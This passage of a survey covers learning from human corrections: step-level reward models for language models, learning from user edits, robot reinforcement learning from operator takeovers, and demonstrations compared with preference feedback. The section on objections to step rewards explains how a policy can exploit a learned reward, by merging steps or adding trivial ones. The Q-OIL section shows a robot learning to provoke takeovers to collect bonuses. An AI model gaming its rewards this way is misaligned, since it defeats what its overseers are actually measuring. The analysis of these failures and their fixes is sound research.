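Suppose a caption has 20 tokens and a person replaces two of them. With equal weights, the changed tokens carry 10% of the total weight. With γ = 5, N is 18 + 10 = 28, and the changed tokens carry 10/28, or about 36%. Unchanged tokens before the first correction have the same probability in both versions and cancel out, but later ones don't because the text before them is different. The extra weight keeps these incidental differences from outweighing the correction.

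On a test of whether image descriptions mention objects that aren't in the picture, the share of faulty answers fell from 50.5% for the original model to 12.2%. People who checked 146 answers for every kind of error found a smaller drop, from 74.7% to 55.5%. The corrections explain only part of the improvement, because Yu and colleagues also trained the model on a set of carefully labelled questions about images. They also stopped cropping training images at random, since cropping can remove objects that the text mentions.

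### How often annotators agree

Two workers marked the same 300 answers in Wu and colleagues' study. They agreed about relevance on 83% of sentence parts, about facts on 92% of sentences and about completeness on 85% of answers. They rarely highlighted exactly the same words, so the researchers converted the highlights into judgments on parts of sentences, whole sentences and whole answers.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Around half of the sentence parts contained a relevance error, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Three quarters of the answers were incomplete, and two people judging at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 85% agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks.

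Wu and colleagues report that people agreed more on each of these marks than on which of two whole answers was better, because the definitions were more concrete. The accuracy of the reward models is consistent with this. The model trained on comparisons of whole answers predicted people's choices 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model got 70.9% of its pairs right. But a program built the completeness pairs from the workers' corrections, and such pairs may be more consistent than people's choices.

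Raters find it harder to agree on rare errors. Uesato and colleagues had more than one rater check 200 solutions with right answers for each of their models. For solutions chosen with the step-trained reward model, the raters agreed on an error in 0.5% (about one solution), while at least one rater found an error in 6.5% (about 13). The 3.5% in the table is midway between these figures, and its difference from the outcome model's 4.4% is far too small to trust.

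Language models can also mark text. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared them with skilled human annotators on marking translation errors, propaganda techniques and mistakes in text generated from data. Agreement between the models and the people was only moderate, but the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers, and each mark cost far less.

### Machine-made step labels

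Human step labels are expensive because the annotator must understand every line. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common alternative, in which a language model writes several continuations from each step and the share that reach the known final answer becomes the step's label. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 2 and only one of eight after step 3, the labels are 0.75 and 0.125, and step 3 looks faulty.

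This kind of label estimates the value of a state, with a reward of 1 for the right final answer. It can differ from a human label, which records whether the reasoning is correct. A wrong step can get a high label if the model recovers from it, and a correct step gets a low one if the problem is too hard for the model. The method also works only on questions with a known right answer.

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a reward model that divides an answer into short, meaningful segments and learns a reward for each from human comparisons of whole answers. Christiano and colleagues similarly inferred rewards for single moves from choices between clips. Yin and colleagues describe their results on three standard tests as competitive. Because people never judged individual segments, the segment rewards are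 the model's estimates of what those people valued.

### Objections to step rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models early in its work on the reasoning model R1 and then abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's January 2025 report and lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and that retraining the reward model adds work. For the first version of R1, the company instead used programmed rules that checked the final answer and the format.

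A policy can exploit the way a solution is divided into steps. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, 20 sound steps at 0.98 each give 0.67, while three shakier steps at 0.9 each give 0.73. A policy could therefore raise its score by merging several steps into one. If each good step instead earns +1, the policy can gain by adding trivial steps, much like an agent that collects praise by going in circles.

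DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking applies to learned rewards generally. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the same problem with a reward model for helpfulness, where optimizing for the reward could make the language model worse at complex reasoning. The danger is smaller when a step reward model only chooses among finished solutions, as in the table from Uesato and colleagues. The language model then cannot adapt to the reward model's mistakes, though a search through enough solutions can still find some that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

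Work published since then mostly accepts the objection and tries to limit the damage. *VeriGate* (2026) acknowledges that process reward models improve credit assignment but calls relying on them as the main reward a problem, because policies can exploit their systematic flaws. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks whether each step matches a declared type, for example whether an operation that should return a number does so. Such a program needs no step labels, and a policy can't change its result through clever wording. But a step that adds the wrong two numbers would still pass this kind of check, because it returns a number.

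Researchers have also applied step rewards in areas where it is harder to define a correct step. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most work still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. Its reward model judges answers that draw on retrieved documents, so it checks both the logic of each step and whether the documents support it. The model writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a reward model to judge every step of a biology laboratory protocol and identify the type of error.

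### Learning from users' edits

People who draft text with a language model already correct its output, so collecting their edits takes no extra work from them. Like other corrections, an edit can serve as an example to copy or as a preference label, and an algorithm can also use the amount of editing as a penalty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses methods based on supervision, preferences and rewards and finds that none is always best. A simple combination of them worked best in tests across two domains.

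Real edits may be less reliable than simulated ones. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) points out that an influential 2024 study on news summaries and emails simulated all its edits without drawing on how real users edit. *Actionable Feedback* uses clinicians' changes to medical notes, and its findings cast doubt on the assumption in earlier clinical work that every edit is a correct example to learn from.

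One reason a correction can mislead a model is that the person may know something the model doesn't. Suppose a model writes a note from a recording of an appointment, and the doctor adds a blood-pressure reading that nobody said aloud. The edit improves the note, but a model trained to copy it may learn to add readings it has no source for. Kelly and colleagues' driver caused the same problem by reacting to things outside the car's seven inputs.

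In conversations, users often ask for a change instead of making it themselves. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) used real chat logs to build a test of how well a language model predicts the user's next edit request. Some requests were inherently hard to predict, so Kikuta trained a second model to hold back suggestions that were likely to be wrong. This raised the success rate of the remaining suggestions by 12 to 25 percentage points. The system uses past requests to predict new ones, not to improve the first draft. Training on past requests could not have made the first draft right if the new request depended on something the user hadn't yet mentioned.

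## Human takeovers in robot reinforcement learning, 2023 to 2026

A robot policy that only copies an operator's takeovers, as HG-DAgger's does, can learn the wrong behavior from them. Since 2023, robotics researchers have used takeovers as data for reinforcement learning. The robot also learns from the results of its own attempts, so it can end up better at the task than the person who corrected it.

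### How a robot can outdo its operator

Most of these methods use an actor-critic algorithm. Unlike COACH, which used a person's feedback as the critic, they train a neural network to estimate the value of each action, Q(s, a). The software records every step in a replay buffer, a store of past experience like the one PEBBLE learns from. For each step it draws from the buffer, it moves the critic's estimate towards

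r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would choose there. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

This target is the same whoever chose the action, so the robot can learn from the operator's moves and its own in the same way. In the earlier grid, driving through the mark returns 2, the seven-move detour returns 3 and the five-move detour returns 5. If the trainer knows only the seven-move detour, a robot with a critic learns from the trainer's takeovers that this detour is better than driving through the mark. If the robot later finds the five-move detour by chance, the critic will rate it higher and the policy will change again.

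On a real robot, the reward is usually 1 when the task succeeds and 0 at every other step. A robot that moves almost at random may never succeed, so takeovers also help by bringing it to successes it can learn from.

### RLIF: a penalty for provoking a takeover

*RLIF: Interactive Imitation Learning as Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the timing of takeovers as the reward. The robot receives a penalty for the step just before the operator takes control, so nobody has to write a reward for the task itself. Lin, Deng and colleagues point out in *UniIntervene++* (2026) that this relaxes the assumption that the operator's actions are nearly optimal.

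If the penalty is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a step that leads straight to a takeover is worth −1, the step before it −0.9, and the one before that −0.81. The critic also lowers the value of earlier steps, which helps if the operator takes over a few steps after the real mistake.

However, the reward depends on the trainer's attention, because any behavior the trainer doesn't interrupt counts as approved, even if the trainer was not watching. If the trainer lets the grid robot pace up and down on clear floor, pacing scores as well as reaching the goal. The trainer therefore has to take over when the robot wastes time as well as when it is about to do damage.

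### HIL-SERL: corrections beside the robot's own experience

Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It rewards success at the task and uses the operator's actions as well as their timing:

1. The operator records some demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer. Later studies typically used 20.
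2. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a hand controller when it goes wrong.
3. The software stores every step in an online buffer and puts the operator's steps in the demonstration buffer too.
4. Each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer.

Using two buffers increases the share of human actions in each training batch. If the operator controls the robot for 10% of the practice, that share is about 55% with two buffers, compared with about 10% with one. The policy is not trained to copy these actions directly, so they affect it only through the critic.

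*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) compared HIL-SERL with imitation on a real robot arm. The imitation policies learned from 20 or 100 demonstrations, while HIL-SERL started with 20 and then practised for 20 minutes on the easier peg task and 45 minutes on the others. The researchers tested every policy from 50 starting positions and repeated the online training three times.

| Task | Imitation, 20 demonstrations | Imitation, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
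|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easier | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in hole, harder | 28% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Inserting a vent lid | 44% | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 88% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

On the three insertion tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded more often than a policy trained to imitate 100 demonstrations. Its successful insertions took 2.0 to 2.7 seconds, compared with 2.9 to 6.0 seconds for the imitation policy. On the cable tasks, where the robot has to guide a cable around an obstacle and then plug it in, HIL-SERL learned nothing useful in 45 minutes.

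The vent lid illustrates a drawback of letting a robot depart from what people showed it. The lid has to go in one edge first, because forcing it through the opening could damage the parts, but HIL-SERL sometimes forced it through. Counting those attempts as successes would raise its score from 84% to 100%.

Res-HIL keeps an imitation policy fixed and learns a small adjustment to each of its actions. The adjustment starts at zero, so the robot initially follows the fixed policy, which was trained on 20 demonstrations. When the operator takes over, Res-HIL trains the adjustment to match the difference between the operator's action and the fixed policy's. Like RLIF, it also penalizes the steps before a takeover, by 0.05 for the last step, 0.03 for the one before and 0.018 for the one before that, compared with a reward of 10 for success.

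On the easier peg task, Iavorskaia and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Without the penalty, the policy reached 92% success in 30 minutes, but the operator had to keep intervening. Without the imitation of human actions, it reached only 20%. The timing of takeovers helped, but what the operator did during them mattered much more on this task.

Takeovers may save less human time than they save in demonstrations. Recording 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for the peg, 45 for the vent and 60 for the cable. At that rate, Res-HIL's 20 demonstrations for the harder peg task would take 6 minutes, but someone then had to watch the robot for up to 45 more. For the cable, the total times were nearly equal, at 57 minutes for Res-HIL and 60 for the 100 demonstrations. Res-HIL had a higher success rate on every task.

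Other groups have rerun HIL-SERL as a baseline for their own methods. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with PACT, a method they introduced in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. *OHP-RL* also compared its own method with HIL-SERL, as did Lin and colleagues.

| Study | Tasks | HIL-SERL's success | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
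| Lin and colleagues | Moving a ring, two insertions, wiping a board, folding a towel | 84% on average | 90% on average |
| Liu and colleagues | Five tasks, from pressing a toaster handle to moving a part between pegs | 58% on average | 83% on average |
| *OHP-RL* | Pressing a bell, pushing a ball, moving a sandbag | 98%, 36%, 16% | 100%, 70%, 68% |

Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, so these gaps may overstate the real differences. Even so, HIL-SERL's results consistently vary widely between tasks. The method also relies heavily on the operator. In Liu and colleagues' tests, people controlled 47% of the robot's steps during training, and Lin and colleagues report an intervention rate of 54%, rising to 77% for towel folding.

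### Improving a pretrained robot model

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence used corrections to improve a large vision-language-action (VLA) model that had already learned many tasks. VLA models take camera images and a written instruction as input and produce robot movements. The company calls its method RECAP and describes it in *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns from Experience*.

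*ROVE*, the XPENG study with the humanoid robot, describes how RECAP works. A critic uses the robot's experience in deployment to estimate the advantage of each short sequence of actions. The model then learns to imitate the recorded sequences, with a label for high or low advantage as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the software sets this label to high. Failures can stay in the training data because their labels distinguish them from the actions the robot should take.

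RECAP uses ordinary supervised learning for every training step, which avoids updating a huge model by trial and error. But it gives all of the operator's corrections the favourable label, which is safe only if people correct robots well.

### When people step in, and how well they correct

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people with experience of remote robot control each supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs. The researchers separately trained a strong policy for each task and used its value functions, V\* and Q\*, to judge both the robot and the people.

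People seemed to react to a recent lack of progress rather than to single bad actions. V\* had levelled off or fallen over the steps before a takeover, but the robot's latest action was about as good, relative to the best one available, as at other times. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the result partly reflects those instructions.

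The operators' corrections were often poor. The researchers estimated how many steps the robot would need to finish after each action if it acted as well as possible from then on. After a correction, it would need 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended further from success than it started. The operator's action was better than the robot's proposed action in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the operator.

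Operators also tended to use a different strategy from the one the robot finally learned. In the states where people had intervened, the finished policy favored other actions, whose Q\* values were at least as high as those of the operators' actions. People and finished policies succeeded about equally often, in 70% to 80% of attempts. Teegavarapu and colleagues think the two had found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Training a robot to copy one solution while it is learning the other gives it conflicting signals.

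These measurements depend on Q\*, which the researchers learned from one policy's experience. If that policy never grasped from the left, Q\*'s estimates for those grasps may be too low, and some good corrections would look like mistakes. People also take over in awkward situations, so their corrections are harder to make than demonstrations that begin from a normal start.

### A model of when people take over

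Real operators are slow and expensive, so researchers often test algorithms with simulated takeovers, just as they test preference learning with scripted teachers. RLIF's simulated operator stepped in when the robot's current action was much worse than a reference policy's. Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced this rule with one based on progress:

P(takeover at time t) = α if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

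Here k is the number of steps to look back, δ is the threshold for progress, and α and β are probabilities. Values of k = 9 and δ = −0.158 best fitted the human data.

With a negative threshold, a takeover requires the value to fall, although the researchers describe takeovers as a response to stalled progress. With a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.99, a state 40 steps from success is worth 0.67 and one 67 steps away is worth 0.51. The value would have to fall by about that difference, 0.16, within nine steps to cross the threshold, which could happen if the robot dropped the object but not if it just hovered.

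On held-out data, the progress model predicted 61% of the real takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. The older rule predicted 45% of them, and 11.4% of its predictions were correct. Random guessing scored 8.4% on both measures. Recent progress therefore predicts takeovers better than the older rule does.

The researchers then tested whether simulated takeovers would favor the same algorithms as real ones. Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in all. When the progress model replaced the people, the six methods finished in the same order (a rank correlation of 1.0). The older rule and random takeovers gave different orders; HG-DAgger, for example, looked better under the older rule.

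Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But the human ranking comes from only four people and two tasks, and two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL. If four other volunteers had produced a ranking with two neighbouring methods swapped, the correlation would have been 0.94. The result supports the progress model over its rivals on these tasks but does not show that it would predict rankings elsewhere.

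### Q-OIL's two critics

If corrections are useful hints but poor examples, a robot should try them without committing to them. Q-OIL encourages this by adding a bonus, b, to the reward for every step the operator controls. The bonus makes the robot more likely to repeat the operator's actions, and the robot then learns from the task reward whether those actions were any good.

With a single critic, the bonus would also reward the mistakes that provoke takeovers. Suppose the grid robot is two moves from the goal, in a cell worth 8. Stepping back loses 1 point and leads to a cell worth 7, so it is worth 6. Now suppose the trainer always takes over in that second cell and steers the robot through the three remaining moves to the goal, with a bonus of 1 for each. The critic learns that the cell is worth 7 + 3 = 10. Stepping back is then worth 9, more than the 8 for going forward, so the robot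 learns to move away from the goal to trigger a takeover.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

- task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The bonus b is 0 on steps that the robot controls. Both critics use the task critic to estimate future reward, and the task critic never receives a bonus. On the grid, the optimistic critic raises the value of the trainer's first move from 7 to 8, so the robot is more likely to try that move if it reaches the same cell. The value of stepping back stays at 6 because the task critic still gives the resulting cell a value of 7.

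The policy maximises the optimistic critic's value estimate and also imitates the corrections, with a small weight on imitation. As the robot improves and takeovers become rarer, a smaller share of the steps in the buffer carry a bonus, so the task reward gradually has more influence on training.

In simulation, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 barely changed Q-OIL's success, but a version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew. On a 20-by-20 grid, the single critic spread the bonus to every cell the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck.

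With the four human supervisors, Q-OIL did better than every other method. HG-DAgger made some progress, but HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. HIL-SERL succeeded in other studies with longer training, so this result is mainly about learning speed. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest operators. When a simulated operator never failed, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive.

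Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to adjust a pretrained vision-language-action model on a two-armed robot. They compared it with the same kind of training without the bonus:

| Task | Without the bonus | Q-OIL | Share of steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25% without the bonus, 18% with Q-OIL |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 24% without the bonus, 11% with Q-OIL |

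The coffee results are three successes against seven, with ten attempts per method. One person supervised all the training on the single-arm robot, where Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the alternatives'. That advantage might differ with a supervisor who intervenes earlier or steers less well.

### Reading a takeover as a preference

At the moment of a takeover, the robot has proposed one action and the operator has chosen another. *OHP-RL* stores the two as a preference pair, with the operator's action preferred. It trains the policy on the task reward as usual and adds a loss for each pair:

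g(s) · (‖a − a_human‖ − ‖a − a_rejected‖)

Here a is the policy's current action, and the double bars denote the distance between two actions. Lowering the loss moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The factor g(s), which the paper calls a gate, sets how much weight this pair of actions gets in state s.

The gate is trained to match logistic(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a)), where Q is the critic's rating of an action. If the critic rates the operator's action 1 point higher than the policy's, the target is 0.73. If the policy improves and the critic then rates its action 1 point higher than the operator's, the target falls to 0.27. Training also pushes the gate towards 0 in states from the robot's unassisted practice, so that a preference learned in one situation isn't applied to unrelated ones.

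In the bell test, the robot should press the button from above, because contact from the side can tip the bell over. Replacing the learned gate with a constant 0.5 lowered success from 100% to 76%. Removing the task reward lowered it to 34%, which suggests that the preferences could not replace the reward.

*OHP-RL* had its clearest lead in pushing the ball, with 70% success compared with 46% for SILRI, a method that adds imitation of takeovers to reinforcement learning, and 26% for HG-DAgger. With the sandbag, it led SILRI by only 68% to 66%. The researchers then had the operator move the arm to a safe area without trying to advance the task, and success fell to 30% for SILRI and 52% for OHP-RL. This fits the idea that learning from preference pairs depends less on the exact correction than imitation does, because a pair also teaches which action to avoid. The paper doesn't report how many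 people operated the robot or how many attempts each percentage covers.

Liu and colleagues use the same kind of pair to solve a different problem. Suppose the robot makes a mistake, the operator rescues it, and the episode ends in success 50 steps after the mistake. With γ = 0.98, the success reward of 1 can still add 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, to the mistake's estimated value, so the critic treats the mistake as a step towards success.

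Their method, PACT, corrects the critic after each such episode:

1. A small network, trained on the 20 demonstrations, estimates how far the task has progressed at each step.
2. The software looks for a drop in progress before the takeover and marks the stretch from there as suspect.
3. It compares the critic's estimates for the robot's action and the operator's action at the takeover. If the critic rates the robot's action higher, the difference is the size of the error.
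4. It subtracts that difference from the critic's targets in the suspect stretch. The last step gets the full subtraction and the first only about 5% of it.

If the critic scores the robot's action 0.5 and the operator's 0.4, the target for the last suspect step falls by 0.1. If the critic already scores the operator's action higher, PACT subtracts nothing, even when the critic's estimates for the earlier steps are too high. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the operator's action and away from the robot's.

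Across five tasks, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. The operator's share of steps was 32% with PACT and 47% with HIL-SERL, and average training time was 63 minutes instead of 81. The largest gain was on the hardest task, moving a part between pegs, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. The study compared PACT only with HIL-SERL, so it doesn't show how PACT compares with imitation or OHP-RL.

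The evidence that PACT makes the critic more accurate is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared the critic's estimates in the suspect stretches with the rewards that followed. HIL-SERL's estimates were too high on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11, and PACT's were too low, by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's error was larger on four of the five tasks. However, those rewards included the benefit of the human takeover, so a lower estimate may be right for a robot working without human help.

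### Using the good parts of a takeover

In *ROVE*, HG-DAgger performed worse than the demonstration-only policy on both humanoid tasks, and the robot often hesitated the way its operators had. The study's own method is meant to learn the operators' recoveries without their fumbling.

It divides an episode with a takeover into the robot's attempt, the operator's adjustment to the robot's pose, and the recovery. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the end of the adjustment subtracts 500. The critic therefore gives low values to everything before that point, including the operator's first movements. Placing the penalty at the start of the takeover lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50% in an otherwise identical setup, but this is weak evidence because the difference is three attempts out of 20.

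Recoveries also vary widely in quality. Ordinary training would teach the critic the average result from each state. *ROVE* gives more weight to results above the critic's current estimate than to results below it, using weights τ and 1 − τ. Suppose two recoveries from the same state scored −20 and −100. Their average is −60, but with τ = 0.9 the critic's estimate converges to 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−100) = −28. The critic thus learns what a good recovery can achieve, using only results that have occurred.

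This critic judges states without needing to know the robot's actions, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The software labels the 30% of action sequences with the highest advantage as good and trains the policy with those labels, much as RECAP does. After three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task (20 attempts) and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task (30 attempts). *ROVE* also had a higher average success rate than RECAP on the same robot. Adding more demonstrations improved the imitation policy too, but that policy rarely learned to recover from a failure.

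Wang and Wang (2026) propose a simpler filter in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*. For each stored state, the critic scores the stored action and the action the policy would choose now, and the policy imitates whichever scores higher. In the grid example, a robot that still drives through the mark would copy the trainer's seven-move detour, because the detour scores 3 and driving through the mark scores 2. Once the robot had found the five-move detour, it would keep its own route.

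This filter depends on the critic, which Wang and Wang train on the total reward that followed each action in the recorded episode. That total includes reward from the operator's later actions, so a mistake can score highly if the operator then rescues the robot. PACT is designed to remove this error.

In a simulated peg task, the method reached 99% success in about 20 minutes, while HIL-SERL needed over three hours to reach 100%. HIL-SERL's time included all its training, but the other methods were timed only from when the software saved the first version of the policy. Wang and Wang also report 99% success in 30 minutes on a real USB insertion task, compared with five hours for HIL-SERL. However, each of the six methods has exactly the same success rate on the real task as on the simulated one, ranging from 30% for the worst to 100% for the best. Six exact matches are very unlikely by chance,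 and the paper doesn't explain them. Wang and Wang had also only planned the tests that would show which part of the method matters, so its speed advantage needs confirmation.

### Earlier takeovers and automatic ones

The operator can also take over before the robot makes a mistake. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset that draws the robot's planned path in the room, and takes control if the path leads towards an error. During the takeover, the headset continues to show what the robot would do, and the operator hands back control when the plan looks right.

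The software pairs each rejected plan with the movements that replaced it and trains the policy to prefer the replacement. This combines imitation with preferences, but it isn't reinforcement learning because it uses no task reward. After five correction episodes for each setup, average success was 70% for one type of policy and 77% for another, compared with 44% and 58% for HG-DAgger. Policies trained on early corrections also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements. Late corrections teach a robot to back up and try again, and it may then do so when nothing is wrong.

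Lin and colleagues use software to perform most takeovers. Their system learns when to let the robot's policy act, when to steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path and when to run a programmed sequence of movements. The policy would get no practice if this assistance worked too well, so the system regularly makes the robot continue alone, for longer stretches as it succeeds. The human intervention rate was 0.8%, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, and the success rate was 90%, compared with 84%. The programmed sequence can run only when the software can locate the objects and find a workable plan, and a person must still be ready to stop the robot if something goes wrong.

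## Feedback and demonstrations compared, 2018 to 2026

Robots that learned from a person taking control during a task often did better than robots that only imitated a person, but someone still had to operate them. Comparing clips takes much less skill, but each comparison gives the agent much less information. The choice between demonstrations and feedback depends on how much information each provides, how long each takes to give, how much skill each requires, and whether the agent needs to become better than its teacher.

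An answer that carries little information can still be useful if it is quick to give. Choosing between two clips provides at most one bit. Driving the grid robot for six moves means choosing one of 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, which provides up to 12 bits. Some of those bits are irrelevant to the reward, such as whether the trainer passed the mark on the left or the right. The contractors in 2017 took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so a person could make 12 to 20 comparisons in the minute that one careful demonstration might take.

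### Starting from demonstrations on Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimated that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. They also saw that an agent acting at random gives the person little worth comparing, a problem that PEBBLE's exploration phase later addressed. In their method, the agent therefore first learns to imitate an expert's recorded games. It then trains on comparisons of clips of its own play, as in the 2017 method.

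The agent learns to estimate the value of each action. A permanent extra term in its training objective pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above those of the alternatives by a set margin, so the demonstrations continue to influence the agent after practice begins.

The researchers tested the method on nine games, with schedules of between about 1,100 and 6,800 labels. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, 6,800 labels would take 6 to 9 hours. A scripted teacher gave the labels in most runs, and contractors gave them in the others. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but the effect varied greatly between games:

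| Games | Effect of adding demonstrations to preference labels |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | The agent made no progress with labels alone |
| Hero | Large gain; without demonstrations, extra labels didn't help |
| Qbert | 1,100 labels with demonstrations beat 6,800 without |
| BeamRider, Breakout, Pong | No significant difference |
| Seaquest | Possibly harmful |
| Enduro | Harmful |

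The researchers had added Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero because these games are hard to explore. An agent playing them may never do anything that merits positive feedback, and a demonstration leads it to places where it can start to learn. Results improved significantly with only 20% of the demonstrations, usually a single recorded episode, and half of the demonstrations worked about as well as the full set. In Enduro, the expert played relatively badly, so imitation held the agent back.

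Adding preference labels to demonstrations also helped. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven games according to the paper's summary, but in every game except Private Eye according to its detailed results. In Private Eye, the labels seriously hurt performance unless the software also generated labels ranking clips from the demonstrations above clips of the agent's early play. The combined method surpassed human players in two of the nine games.

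### Ranking poor demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning rarely produces an agent much better than its demonstrator, because it fits a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. If the trainer always drives through a mark, driving through marks has to score well under the learned reward.

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) avoided this by asking a person to rank the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a clip from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one. It trains a reward model on these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. The agent then trains against the reward model without further human input.

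Suppose a trainer who is clumsy with the controls drives the grid robot to the goal twice, in eight moves each time. The first drive enters two marked cells and returns −8, and the second enters one and returns −3. A robot that imitates these drives will keep hitting marks. T-REX learns that the second drive was better, and since the drives differ by one mark, its reward model learns to penalise marks. A robot that maximises this reward will look for a route with no marks, even though neither drive showed it one.

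This works only if the trainer cares about the difference between good and bad drives. If the second drive also kept closer to the left-hand wall, the reward model might learn to reward being near the wall, and the robot would drive even closer to it.

Cutting the drives into clips produces some wrong labels. A clip from the better drive may include that drive's only mark, while the clip from the worse drive shows only clear floor. Brown and colleagues accept these errors because clips provide many more training examples. A ranking of 12 demonstrations contains at most log₂(12!) bits of information, or about 29, but clips let them train the reward model on 5,000 pairs, with 50 steps in each clip.

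T-REX often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration it was given, on simulated robots and Atari games. It tolerated errors in the ranking of demonstrations. It could also do without a ranking when the demonstrations came from a learner that was gradually improving, by assuming that later attempts were better. It learns from observations alone, so recordings don't need to include the demonstrator's actions.

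The robot tests made extrapolation easier than it might be with human demonstrations. The researchers trained an agent on the true reward, collected demonstrations from it at various stages of training, and ranked them by their true returns. In all three robot tasks, the aim was to move forward as fast as possible without falling, so a reward model that learned to reward speed could extrapolate a long way. A person's failed attempts at housework may not differ mainly in a single quality like speed.

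Brown and colleagues also explain why the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues often did much worse than their demonstrators despite thousands of labels. The margin term keeps favouring the expert's actions even when the reward model favours others. An agent needs demonstrations to get started, but holding it to them limits how well it can perform.

### When the controls are hard to use

T-REX needs someone who can produce several attempts, even if they are poor. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, tested what happens when ordinary people find the controls difficult. They asked 15 people, none of whom knew the system, to teach a robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. The participants moved the arm's gripper with a keyboard and taught the robot in two ways:

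- Inverse reinforcement learning: five demonstrations.
- DemPref, the researchers' method: one demonstration, then 15 comparisons of paths chosen by the robot.

The researchers had used simulations to choose the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons so that both methods would learn the true reward about equally well. With a simulated teacher, four extra demonstrations were therefore about as useful as 15 comparisons. But when people did the teaching, they judged that DemPref's robot did the task better, and they preferred it for future use (p < 0.05 for both).

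Many participants struggled with the keyboard, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". Poor demonstrations were probably not the only reason for the difference. Inverse reinforcement learning often put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the researchers moved the block closer to the arm for a test, some of the robots trained this way didn't try to reach the goal. Bıyık and colleagues expected better-chosen features and more varied training scenes to fix this.

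DemPref required less skill, but ratings of how easy the two methods were to use did not differ reliably (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting, and several people complained about it. Comparing video clips that the software has prepared in advance avoids this wait.

In separate simulations, the robot learned as much about the reward from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as it did from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in the arm task. In the arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, it learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one because poor demonstrations made it confident about the wrong rewards.

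Bıyık and colleagues also proved that collecting demonstrations first is never worse, on average, than collecting them after the comparisons. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it is collected, but a robot that already has one can choose more informative comparisons.

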